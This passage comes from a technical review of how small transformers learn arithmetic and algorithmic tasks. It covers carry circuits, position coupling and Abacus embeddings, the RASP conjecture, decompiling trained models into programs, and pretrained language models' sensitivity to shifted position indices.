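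Two parts of the account are less certain. Quirke and Barez didn't test directly how the feed-forward network combines the heads' results, and they didn't work out the variant the model uses for the first two answer digits.

### Carries across many digits

The one-layer model is about 99% accurate, and long carries account for many of its errors. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports on 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers, trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Long carries and other rare cases were made more common in the training data, and 29 of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

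The larger models give each digit pair one of three carry states: yes, no or uncertain. A pair that sums to 9 is uncertain, because it produces a carry only if it receives one. The model resolves an uncertain pair by taking the state of the next lower place, and the units are never uncertain because nothing comes before them. For 555 + 448, this gives:

| Place | Pair | Last digit of the sum | Carry state | Resolved carry |
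|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | uncertain | yes |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | uncertain | yes |

Each answer digit is the last digit of the total when its pair of digits is added to the resolved carry from the place below. The tens and hundreds both become 0, and the final carry supplies the leading 1 of 1003. The model can compute this 1 before it writes any other digit.

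Subtraction works the same way, with borrows instead of carries and equal digits as the uncertain case. The answer can be positive, as in 325 − 129, or negative, as in 325 − 329, so for each place the models compute both the first digit minus the second and the second minus the first, then use the one that fits the sign. Models trained only on subtraction mostly missed the accuracy target, so the evidence for this algorithm comes mainly from models that do both operations.

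Quirke and colleagues searched each model for nodes that perform these subtasks, where a node is one attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. They found every required subtask, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate models that could add. In four of the models, they copied activations between runs to change only the deciding carry, and exactly the answer digits that depended on that carry changed.

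A search for expected subtasks might find them even where they contribute little to the model's answers. To check this, Quirke and colleagues kept only the mapped nodes of a five-digit model, 48 out of 152, and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when the 48 nodes were chosen at random. In a harsher test, they replaced the other nodes' activity with activity from other inputs, and the model kept 62%.

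The same test showed that the map of a six-digit model that adds and subtracts was incomplete. With only the mapped nodes, the model kept about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The search had missed the attention heads that deliver the borrow, because several heads do this at once and ablating any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring about ten nodes raised the figure to at least 94%.

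### Why these circuits could be read

These models split their work by position, but researchers could still describe the models' computations and predict their errors. So dividing a computation by position does not by itself make it unreadable.

The layout made the circuit easier to interpret because every position has a known meaning. One index always holds the hundreds digit of the second number, for example, so researchers can check whether a node there computes something about the hundreds. In the bracket task, nothing distinguishes index 217 from index 218, so knowing that a head attends more to one of them doesn't help explain what the head does.

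The same few subtasks also recur at every digit position. A 15-digit model has twelve middle answer digits, and an explanation of one applies to the other eleven. The algorithm can therefore be described much more briefly than by listing the nodes that run it. The models used 22 attention nodes for five-digit numbers and 66 for thirteen-digit numbers, but the algorithm was the same.

The model's subtasks do not always follow the order of the digits. In one six-digit model, the base additions run from the highest place to the lowest, but one head computes carry states at four successive tokens for the hundreds, thousands, tens and ten-thousands, in that order. A researcher who did not know that addition needs carry states might have taken this for an arbitrary pattern.

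Quirke and Barez also chose to analyse the three-head version of their model because it had the clearest attention pattern. With two heads, one head took on several subtasks, and with four, two heads shared a single subtask. The addition models were also accurate, unlike the bracket-counting model with absolute embeddings, so there was an exact algorithm to find.

### What happens beyond the trained width

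A circuit for adding six-digit numbers has nodes for six pairs of digits and none for a seventh. Quirke and colleagues trained a separate model for each number length, so the evidence about longer numbers comes from other models.

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models to add numbers of up to five digits. The models had no causal mask and predicted all answer digits at once. The digits of each number were in the usual order, followed by padding tokens (the underscores in `12_+39_`). With absolute embeddings, the best model got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none with ten or more digits. The best models with a learned relative encoding got 99.9% right at ten digits and 98.3% at 15, but 21.3% at 20.

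The errors suggest that the absolute models had learned each place separately. When Jelassi and colleagues removed carries from the task, these models still failed on longer numbers, but they usually got the five leftmost answer digits right, the places covered in training. The absolute models also learned the answer digits one at a time during training, while the relative models learned the middle digits together.

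In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe exactly the function their models learn. The models generate one token at a time and use learned absolute position embeddings. The inputs have leading zeros and the usual digit order, and the answer is reversed. After training on four-digit numbers, the models add only the last four digits of each number, so 12,345 + 20,001 gives 2,346 instead of 32,346.

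Missing position vectors can't explain this error, because the leading zeros keep each place at the same index. Training therefore updated the vectors for the higher places, but only on examples with zeros there, so ignoring those places did not increase the training loss. The model had learned a positional shortcut that a single formula describes.

### Modulus 100 and modulus 101

A model can ignore the higher places and still be right if they can't affect the answer. In addition modulo 100, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 100, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. In addition modulo 101, the answer depends on every digit. Xu and colleagues trained models on both tasks with four-digit numbers, in the same format as before. The table gives percent accuracy for these and two other moduli.

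| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 93.5 |
| 150 | 100 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The rule "use only the last four digits" accounts for all four rows. Since 10,000 is 99 × 101 + 1, each ten thousand the model drops changes the remainder modulo 101 by one. For 12,345 + 20,001, it drops three of them and answers 23 instead of 26. With five-digit numbers, the dropped digits add up to between 1 and 18, so the answer is always wrong. With six-digit numbers, the dropped parts add up to exactly 101 about 1% of the time, which makes the answer right by accident. Modulo 150, the answer is right whenever the dropped total, counted in ten thousands, is a multiple of three.

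The modulus-101 model was 100% accurate at every length up to nine digits when Xu and colleagues scored it against this truncated sum instead of the true one. It applied the same rule throughout, and only the modulus determined whether that rule was correct.

Jelassi and colleagues had reported the contrast earlier, but it is less clear in their format. Their models with absolute positions reached 73.3% on ten-digit addition modulo 100. No model learned addition modulo 101 even at five digits, so generalisation to longer numbers could not be tested. Multiplication modulo 101 shows the contrast more clearly, since models learned it at the training lengths and failed on longer numbers.

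The 73.3% is also hard to explain by fixed indices. Because the padding comes after the numbers, the last two digits of a ten-digit number are in positions that held only padding during training. The model must have located many of these digits in another way, perhaps from the plus sign or the padding next to them. Jelassi and colleagues attribute the success to the fixed length of the answer but don't trace the mechanism.

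### Giving equal digits equal indices

If the difficulty lies in lining up the digits, an index that encodes place value should remove it. Two groups tried this independently in 2024. In position coupling, Cho and colleagues keep a learned absolute embedding but give digits of equal place value the same index. They pad the numbers to equal length and reverse the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes:

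| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled index | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Within a problem, digits with the same place value share one index, however long the numbers are. Here, all the units digits have index 8. The starting index, here 6, is random in training, as in Chang and Bisk's counting experiments.

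Models trained on up to 30 digits got more than 95% of 200-digit additions entirely right, and their embedding table allowed nothing longer. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit additions. Models with ordinary consecutive indices and a random start also had every position vector trained, but they did not generalise well, so on this task the model also needed indices that line up the digits.

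The coupled model can also be interpreted. In a one-layer model with two heads, one head attends to the two input digits the model must add next. The other detects carries by attending to the previous pair of digits and the answer digit already written for that pair. In the example, the tens digits 5 and 4 sum to 9, but the answer digit is 0, so that place must have received a carry and must pass one on. Because the answer is written in reverse, each digit already written includes any carry into its place, and the model doesn't need to follow a long chain of carries in one step.

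The same two heads do this at every digit place, so the circuit doesn't need new nodes for longer numbers. Cho and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for very long inputs. With 37 coordinates per token, one layer could add 1,022-digit numbers. The attention patterns in the trained model closely resemble those in the proof.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) call their version Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They reverse all numbers and use no zero-padding. The index counts from the start of each number, so `75+86=` has the indices 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0. In training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100.

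Models with Abacus embeddings were trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. On longer problems of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer averaged 92.9% accuracy, and a version that runs the same layers repeatedly averaged 99.1%. The models also solved some problems with 120 digits, six times the training length, where the previous record was 2.5 times. Position indices started at 100 or lower during training, so they reached at most 119. As with any table of absolute positions, the embeddings for later indices are untrained.

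### More numbers and multiplication

Place value alone doesn't tell a model which of several numbers to add next. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, therefore give each token a second index that identifies the number. They also train the model to write out a running total, reversed, after each addition. For 57 + 48 + 96, the sequence is

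`057+048+096=000>750>501>102`

Each new total needs only the previous total and one more input number. Without the written steps, a model adding eleven numbers attended to eleven digits at once, and this count grows with the number of inputs.

The models trained on sums of up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. The best configuration, with two layers of two heads, reached a median accuracy of at least 90% on every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Models trained with the same written steps but no coupled indices failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, the researchers gave each token three indices and also wrote out the partial products. Models trained on factors of up to ten digits then multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

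### How much the designer supplies

One objection to these successes is that the designer has solved part of the problem for the model. A program outside the network finds the start of each number, counts the digits and gives the model an index marking which ones belong together, whereas the best NoPE model in the bracket task computed the region labels itself. The model with coupled indices still has to learn digit sums and carries, but not alignment. Its results therefore show that transformers can learn an addition rule that extends to longer numbers once the digits are lined up, but not that they would learn the alignment through training.

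McLeish and colleagues make this division deliberately. They suspected that alignment was a bigger obstacle than the addition itself, and the large gain from their embeddings supports that. Supplying one missing step is a reasonable way to study why ordinary models fail. It is less useful as a general remedy because someone has to know the task's structure first. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their designs rely heavily on intuition and apply only where the structure is well defined.

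In partial defence, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that length generalisation is impossible in general unless the model gets extra information, such as the symmetries of the task. For example, the truncated sum fits every four-digit training example as well as true addition does, so those examples cannot distinguish the two. A relative encoding also supplies the information that only distances matter, but this assumption is much less specific than an index for place value.

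The extra information can also come from the data. Jelassi and colleagues trained a model with a relative position encoding to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit first number, the model reached nearly 100% on 35-digit problems. A model with absolute embeddings needed about ten times as many long examples. This method requires no knowledge of how multiplication works, but it extended the model only to the lengths in the added examples. When those examples covered only even lengths, the model failed on odd ones.

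## Recovering programs from trained models: do the ones that generalise turn out to be readable?

Some readable addition circuits worked on longer numbers, but others were tied to a fixed width. We can only tell whether readability and generalisation usually go together by examining many models with the same method. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did this with a procedure that tries to turn a trained transformer into a short program. They were testing a conjecture about which tasks transformers learn in a way that generalises to longer inputs.

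### The RASP conjecture

RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some lines apply one function to every element, like a feed-forward network. Others let each position collect information from the positions that meet some condition, like an attention head. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

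Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

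RASP-L mainly restricts what a program can do with indices. A program can compare two indices or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do arithmetic such as halving an index. Zhou and colleagues expect that position embeddings that learned to support halving on 20 tokens would not support it on 50. If the length varies, the midpoint rule in the trigger task requires halving, so it isn't a simple program by this measure. That fits the finding that mixed lengths weaken the rule.

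They tested the conjecture on models with learned absolute embeddings. During training, they filled the context window with several independent examples and shifted the contents at random, so that every position embedding was trained. They could write short RASP-L programs for four of their tasks but not for the other three.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect at twice the training length |
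| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training up to length 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
| Sort | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to length 35 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | no | fails |
| Add | no | chance with five or more extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | no | chance with five or more extra tokens |

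Variety also mattered. The counting models did not generalise at all when every training sequence had the same length.

Changing the format of a task can give it a short program. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit to mark its place and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes `a5b4+a3b7>b1a9`. The model can line up the digits by matching letters, without index arithmetic. Most models trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. The letters serve the same purpose as coupled indices, but are part of the input instead of the position embedding.

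The conjecture predicts how a trained model behaves. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model's weights resemble the program, and accuracy on long inputs is not enough to determine whether they do.

### What long inputs can teach a model with absolute embeddings

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved part of the conjecture for an idealised learner rather than for ordinary training. For each context length n, the learner starts with the transformers that have n absolute position embeddings and answer correctly on all inputs up to length n/2. It then picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights.

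Under the theorem, this choice is guaranteed to be right on all inputs up to length n, once n is large enough, if a single idealised transformer can do the task at every length while using position in only two ways. Its position embeddings may repeat with a fixed period, which lets it pick out every third token, for example. Its attention may favour particular distances up to a fixed maximum, such as one token back.

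These limits leave only a finite number of algorithms that are as simple as the correct one. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it when the training inputs become that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers do not meet the condition. To prove this, Huang, Yang and colleagues cut the input in half and ask how much information about the first half is needed to process the second. Beyond a short distance, the idealised transformer can get this information only through averages over groups of tokens, and the number of groups stays fixed as the input grows. Describing an average over N tokens takes a number of bits proportional to log N, whereas a random string of N binary symbols takes N bits. At N = 1,000, an average takes about 10 bits and the string takes 1,000. For long enough inputs,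 a fixed number of averages therefore cannot carry all the information in the string.

#### The role of translation invariance

The theorem also assumes that the learner considers only translation-invariant transformers. In the four-term expansion of a first-layer logit, this means the position-position term depends only on distance and the two mixed terms do not change with position. Huang, Yang and colleagues require the same of the corresponding products in later layers.

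This assumption rules out a rule such as "index 9 reads index 5". The theorem therefore applies only if the model's algorithm is the same wherever the input appears, and it doesn't show that training avoids positional shortcuts.

To show why the assumption matters, Huang, Yang and colleagues built a transformer by hand that violates it. The model performs the induction-head task, which requires storing the previous token at each position. It has two versions of this step. With a context of 100 positions, tokens in the last quarter use one version and all earlier tokens use the other. The version for late tokens wrongly stores the token two places back, instead of the previous one, in the first 25 positions.

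An input of up to 50 tokens can't reach both the first 25 positions and the last 25, so the flaw never affects an answer and the model is correct wherever the input starts. At length 100, the late tokens use the faulty entries and the model makes mistakes. Untrained vectors don't cause this failure, because all the position embeddings are in use at the shorter lengths.

Huang, Yang and colleagues conjecture that training usually avoids such constructions when the same examples appear at many offsets, partly because one rule for all positions tends to be simpler. They checked five small trained models that generalised well. In most heads, the positional part of the logit hardly varied between pairs of positions the same distance apart. One head in a copying model varied more, but it still gave about 80% of its attention to the previous token at every offset they tested. They did not report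 the same measurement for models that failed to generalise, so it is unclear whether a lack of translation invariance explains those failures.

#### Absolute embeddings can be the better choice

The framework predicts that absolute embeddings help on some tasks, such as copying a string without repeated tokens, which needs the previous-token step and therefore uses position. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models on up to 50 tokens and tested them on 101 to 150. On this copying task, models with absolute embeddings scored 98.6%, while models with no positional encoding (NoPE) scored 4.4%. When the task was to copy every second or third token, the models with absolute embeddings scored 97.7% and 99.0%, and the NoPE models scored zero on both. The NoPE models had five layers, chosen in a wider search, while the models with absolute embeddings had two layers with one head each.

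On the bracket task, models without positional encodings (NoPE) did better than models with absolute ones. This is compatible with the copying result, because reading the previous token requires position information and counting brackets doesn't. The copying models were also trained with each example at a random offset.

#### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem doesn't establish how large n has to be. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives a bound for NoPE transformers with limited numerical precision. If two such transformers agree on every input up to length C, they agree on all inputs. C depends on the size of the models and can be very large.

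Training on random inputs of length C is inefficient. In the worst case the analysis allows, an input distinguishes two models only after completing C steps in order, and each symbol completes the next step with probability one divided by the alphabet size. With two symbols and C = 10, one in 1,024 random inputs of length 10 distinguishes the models, compared with 59% of those of length 20. A few longer training inputs can therefore be more useful than many short ones.

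### From weights to a program

The decompilation method of Huang, Bakalova and colleagues works on transformers with absolute position embeddings like those of GPT-2. It first rewrites the network as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses softmax attention. The program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's index. Each first-layer head becomes four selection lines, one for each term of its attention logit, followed by two lines that average the tokens and the indices with the resulting weights. The method translates later layers the same way, using all the variables defined so far, so every route through the network has its own variable.

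The number of lines grows very quickly with the number of layers. A model with one layer of four heads, trained to find the most frequent token, becomes a program of 56 lines. In this form of the program, each such layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the four heads turn each variable into five and the feed-forward network then doubles the total. In a four-layer model, the last layer starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads needs a line for every pair of variables. Those heads account for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

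Layer norm prevents an exact translation. It divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on everything the vector contains, so the contributions of token and position can't be separated. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a learned constant. The translation is exact if this doesn't change the model's behaviour.

They then prune the program with jointly trained gates. A closed gate replaces a connection's signal with a constant. They prune whole heads and layers first, then individual routes, and finally single terms of the attention logits, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

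In the last stage, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple primitives, such as "same token" or "one place back", and the feed-forward operations with functions such as "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive fits, it pushes the matrix entries towards zero and whole numbers and leaves the interpretation to a person. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the selection operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the feed-forward operations.

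Decompilation counts as successful if the pruned program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. A match means that the program gives the same prediction as the model at every position that counts towards the training loss. Replacing matrices with primitives afterwards can lower the match rate, which fell to 80% for one published program and 86% for another.

### The program for copying a string

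The clearest example is a two-layer model with one attention head per layer, trained to copy strings in which no token repeats. Suppose the string is K D M A and the model has already written K and D after the separator.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | K | D | M | A | separator | K | D |
| Stored previous token | – | start | K | D | M | A | separator | K |

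The first layer selects the previous position and stores its token, which gives the bottom row of the table. The second layer takes the current token, D, and selects position 4, where the stored token is also D. It then copies the token at that position, M, straight to the output. At the separator, a special case makes the model begin with the first token of the string. After the final A, the matching position holds the separator, so there is no ordinary token to copy, and a constant bias makes the model output the end marker.

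This is an induction head, and the method recovered it automatically. With the primitives in place, the program solves the task on 100% of inputs and matches the model on 94%.

The program uses absolute position embeddings in only one step, which is the same at every position. In the matrix of position-position scores, "one place back" appears as a single diagonal line. Singh and colleagues' fixed-distance head learned a similar pattern at its training lengths, but it had no trained vectors for positions beyond those lengths.

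Several other recovered programs use position in a regular way. One model, which has to find the more common symbol in each of three interleaved binary strings, attends to positions whose distance is a multiple of three. Another has to recognise strings with an even number of *a*s. It finds the index of the start token and compares it with the current index, which is necessary because the start token can be anywhere in the context.

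The program for finding the most frequent token does not use position. It averages all the tokens evenly and passes each token's share to the output, so the most common token gets the highest score. Both the 56-line version and the one with over 16 million lines shrank to this three-line program.

### Which models could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained on inputs up to length 50 and tested generalisation on lengths 51 to 150. For the languages, the model had to predict at each position which symbols could come next. They searched over model sizes and training settings and kept the model that generalised best on each task.

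| | Models that generalised | Decompiled | Models that did not | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Each training example started at a random offset, so training covered every position embedding that the longer tests used. Untrained embeddings caused the failures in Singh and colleagues' experiment, but they can't have caused these. However, two positions further apart than the length of the longest training example never occurred together, so training didn't directly constrain the attention between them.

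The contrast also appears between models trained on the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on copying without repeats at each range of lengths.

| Model | Up to 50 | 51 to 100 | 101 to 150 | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, one head each | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | yes |
| The same model at step 1,400 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 81.0 | no |
| The same model at step 1,300 | 99.4 | 93.7 | 50.8 | no |
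| Four layers, four heads each | 100 | 8.3 | 0.0 | no |

The four-layer model had more than enough capacity for the induction-head program and was perfectly accurate at the training lengths, but it learned something else. Differences in the task or in training accuracy can't explain this, though differences in training accuracy did make the comparison between the bracket-counting models uneven.

Some of the table's other failures are less informative because the models hadn't fully learned their tasks even at the training lengths. The best addition model got only half of its problems right, and the best parity model 94%. Such models may have no short program for reasons unrelated to input length. Three of the nine successfully decompiled languages need no attention. For strings made up only of 1s, the whole program is a constant, so it provides little evidence about whether transformers learn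 readable algorithms.

Repeating the training with ten random seeds gives a finer test. A model counts as generalising here if it scores above 90% on inputs of length 101 to 150.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copy in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 |
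| More common bit, three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

Whether these models generalised mostly matched whether they could be decompiled. However, at least three generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three could be decompiled but did not generalise.

### What a failure to decompile means

A failed decompilation doesn't show that a model uses a positional shortcut. When decompilation failed, the usual cause was layer norm. After Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replaced it with a linear operation, no version of the model matched the original on at least 90% of inputs. This can happen even when the model's solution is fully general, as it did for five of the formal languages.

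One of the five is the language of correctly nested brackets with a depth of at most 3. The model for it had one layer and one head and was 100% accurate at every length. The method succeeded for the same kind of language with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, and found programs that compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The depth-3 model probably computes something similar but uses layer norm to do it, since it would be strange if only that model had an unreadable algorithm.

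Another of the five languages consists of strings in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang, Yang and colleagues had proved that no program in C-RASP, a version of RASP built on counting, can recognise an equivalent language. The model still scored 100% on the longer tests. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suspect that their randomly generated test strings were too easy, in which case this model may not have a general solution.

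The 90% criterion is also harder to meet for models that fail on long inputs, because the program has to match the model's outputs, including its wrong answers, on lengths up to 150. A model could follow a simple rule up to length 50 but behave erratically beyond it, and the erratic behaviour alone would make decompilation fail.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues checked this with six models that scored at least 99.4% at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. They could decompile three of the six when they required the program to match the model only up to length 50. Those three models ran a simple procedure on the inputs they had trained on, much like the addition circuits that worked only up to a fixed width. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once the researchers made layer norm linear, even though the models' answers were almost all correct.

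The three successes do not explain why the models fail on longer inputs, where layer norm becomes important and the programs no longer match the models. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues do not show what any of the failing models do with position, so we don't know whether they use separate rules for different positions, respond badly to unfamiliar distances, or fail in some other way.

The random offsets make the simplest positional shortcuts unlikely, because a rule such as "read index 9" would give wrong answers whenever a training example started elsewhere. A model could still learn a more elaborate arrangement that is correct at every offset in training, like the hand-built one with two versions of the previous-token step.

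A positional shortcut could also have a short program. D-RASP allows any matrix of position-position scores, so a single line can give every index its own set of scores. The midpoint rule that Kawata and colleagues found would need only one such line, linking each final index to the middle of the sequence. A short program therefore doesn't guarantee a general algorithm, and a reader still has to look at the matrices.

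Huang, Bakalova and colleagues reply that a failure to decompile is informative, because a model that relies on heuristics that work only at certain lengths may have no short program to recover. They therefore do not expect the method to work on every model. They accept that it can also miss a program that exists, but consider this uncommon.

The reply is partly circular, because its prediction that models that fail on long inputs lack short programs rests on the RASP conjecture, which the experiment is meant to test. Five misses among 14 languages also seem too many to call uncommon. The best support for the reply comes from the three models for which decompilation failed even at the lengths where they worked. Erratic answers to long inputs can't explain why it failed there, though the treatment of layer norm might.

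To reduce that doubt, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also pruned the models with the original layer norm in place. Most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to match their own output, which suggests that their computations really are spread over many components. But the comparison included the generalising models that depend on layer norm, so a dense network doesn't reliably indicate that a solution will fail on longer inputs.

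Readability can also change while accuracy stays the same. One model learned to copy strings in which single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. At step 3,300, its program matched the current token and the previous token separately and added the two scores. After further training, the model instead combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable with a separate entry for every possible triple, or 4,096 entries for 16 ordinary tokens. Both versions generalised to longer inputs, but the later one is harder to read.

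## Pretrained language models: how much they depend on absolute position

Nearly all the models discussed so far each learned one small task. A pretrained language model learns to predict ordinary text, where the same sentence can start almost anywhere in the context, so a rule tied to one index should help it little. Even so, language models with learned absolute embeddings often change their answers when only the position indices change. Models with RoPE do not, although their attention still carries traces of absolute position.

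### The same sentence at different indices

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models on ordinary sentences with every position index raised by the same amount, so that a sentence might start at position 101 instead of 1. Pretraining packs many sentences into each context window, so the models had trained embeddings for the shifted positions. Untrained position vectors, which caused the failure on the fixed-distance task, therefore can't explain a failure here.

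The eleven models came from four families in wide use at the time (RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT) and had between 123 million and 30 billion parameters. The first test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Shifting the position indices sharply reduced the accuracy of every model except RoBERTa, and the models that predict the next token lost the most. Sinha and colleagues tried shifts in steps of ten across most of the context window, but the medium-sized GPT-2 still gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability with no shift.

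Shifting the positions also lowered the OPT models' performance on six tasks that involve common sense, science questions and comparing sentences. With five worked examples in the prompt, performance fell by between 2% and 40%, depending on the task and model, and without examples it fell further. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, and some lost more. The effect was also erratic. On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the largest model did best with a shift of 300.

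Fine-tuning did not remove models' dependence on absolute position. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on three language tasks with position shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300 and tested each model at all four. Scores dropped when the test shift differed from the training shift. Even when the shifts matched, models did worse at non-zero shifts than at zero.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may explain this, but they did not test the idea. A model with a separate vector for each position can learn that a phrase works the same way everywhere only if it has seen enough combinations of words at enough positions, and natural text rarely provides that. Larger models may need even more data to learn it.

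The shifted sentences also differ from anything in pretraining, where a token at index 101 follows a hundred others. In this test, it follows only one or two special tokens. In models that predict the next token, the causal mask also signals how many tokens came before, which here conflicts with the position embedding. Sinha and colleagues think this conflict explains why these models did worst. A model that fails on an isolated sentence starting at index 101 might still handle the same sentence correctly in the middle of a document.

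The first token's position was especially important, since all the models did considerably better when that token kept its usual index and only the rest of the sentence moved. Sinha and colleagues used this milder shift for the results above.

### Shifted indices in 33 models

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 33 public language models. Twelve used learned absolute embeddings, sixteen used RoPE and five used ALiBi. Each model answered 3,000 short questions, such as copying a list of words, adding two small numbers or looking up the value stored under a key.

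When all position indices increased by 256, the twelve models with absolute embeddings lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy and changed 70% to 100% of their answers. Across all shifts that preserved the distances between tokens, the RoPE and ALiBi models changed only 40 of 948,000 answers.

Such shifts can happen in deployment. To process prompts of different lengths together, the software may add padding to the left of the shorter ones. If the position indices count the padding, every real token in those prompts gets a higher index than it would without padding. This padding reduced the accuracy of the absolute-position models as much as the direct shift did.

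Most of these tests also moved the first token. Part of the loss may come from that move, since keeping the first token in place helped the models of Sinha and colleagues. Small shifts can also change the output. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave four absolute models 512-token sequences and shifted the indices by 16, 64 or 256. The most probable next token changed at no fewer than 14% of positions in every combination of model, shift and type of text.

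Zhang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to find an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The models write out their search step by step, and partway through, the researchers raised all the position indices by 16. The success rate of a model with absolute embeddings fell from 52.7% to about 13%, while a RoPE model solved exactly the same puzzles with or without the shift. In a related test on existing search traces, the shift changed only about a quarter of the absolute model's decisions about where to search next. A few wrong decisions can ruin a whole search, which may be why the success rate fell so far.

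#### What the stability of RoPE does and does not mean

Position affects a RoPE logit only through the distance between the two tokens, so adding 256 to every index changes nothing except rounding errors. The same property let Singh and colleagues' RoPE head work at new lengths. Because the RoPE models did not have to learn to ignore the shift, the shift test is weak evidence of what they have learned.

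Changing the distances did affect the RoPE models. In a control condition, Zhang and colleagues raised the indices of all tokens after the first part of the prompt, which left a gap in the numbering. With a gap of 64, accuracy changed by up to 44 percentage points across the three encodings. The change was statistically significant in 63 of the 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size. The correct answers don't depend on the gap, so these models rely on distances that are irrelevant to the task. However, the models never saw an empty gap in training, so this test is as artificial as shifting a sentence.

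Rounding can also break the invariance. The ALiBi models in this study compute the distance penalty from each key's absolute index. In exact arithmetic this gives the same attention weights, but the rounding error grows with the index. With 16-bit numbers, which save memory but are less precise, these models' scores fell by 28 to 36 percentage points after a shift of 1,024 positions.

### GPT-2's second position code

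Shifting the position indices shows that a model's output depends on absolute position, but doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found five attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that output information about the current token's position.

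They found these heads by looking for output that token identity could not explain. For each head, they measured the average attention between every pair of token types in a large collection of web text. They used these averages to predict the head's output from the tokens in its context, ignoring the tokens' order. They ranked the model's 144 heads by how much their actual output differed from the prediction. Five of the top seven carry positional information, four in the second layer and one in the third.

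For a given type of token, between 90% and 99% of the variation in these heads' output follows a smooth function of the token's position. Between 61% and 67% of the variation comes directly from the position embedding, multiplied by one fixed matrix.

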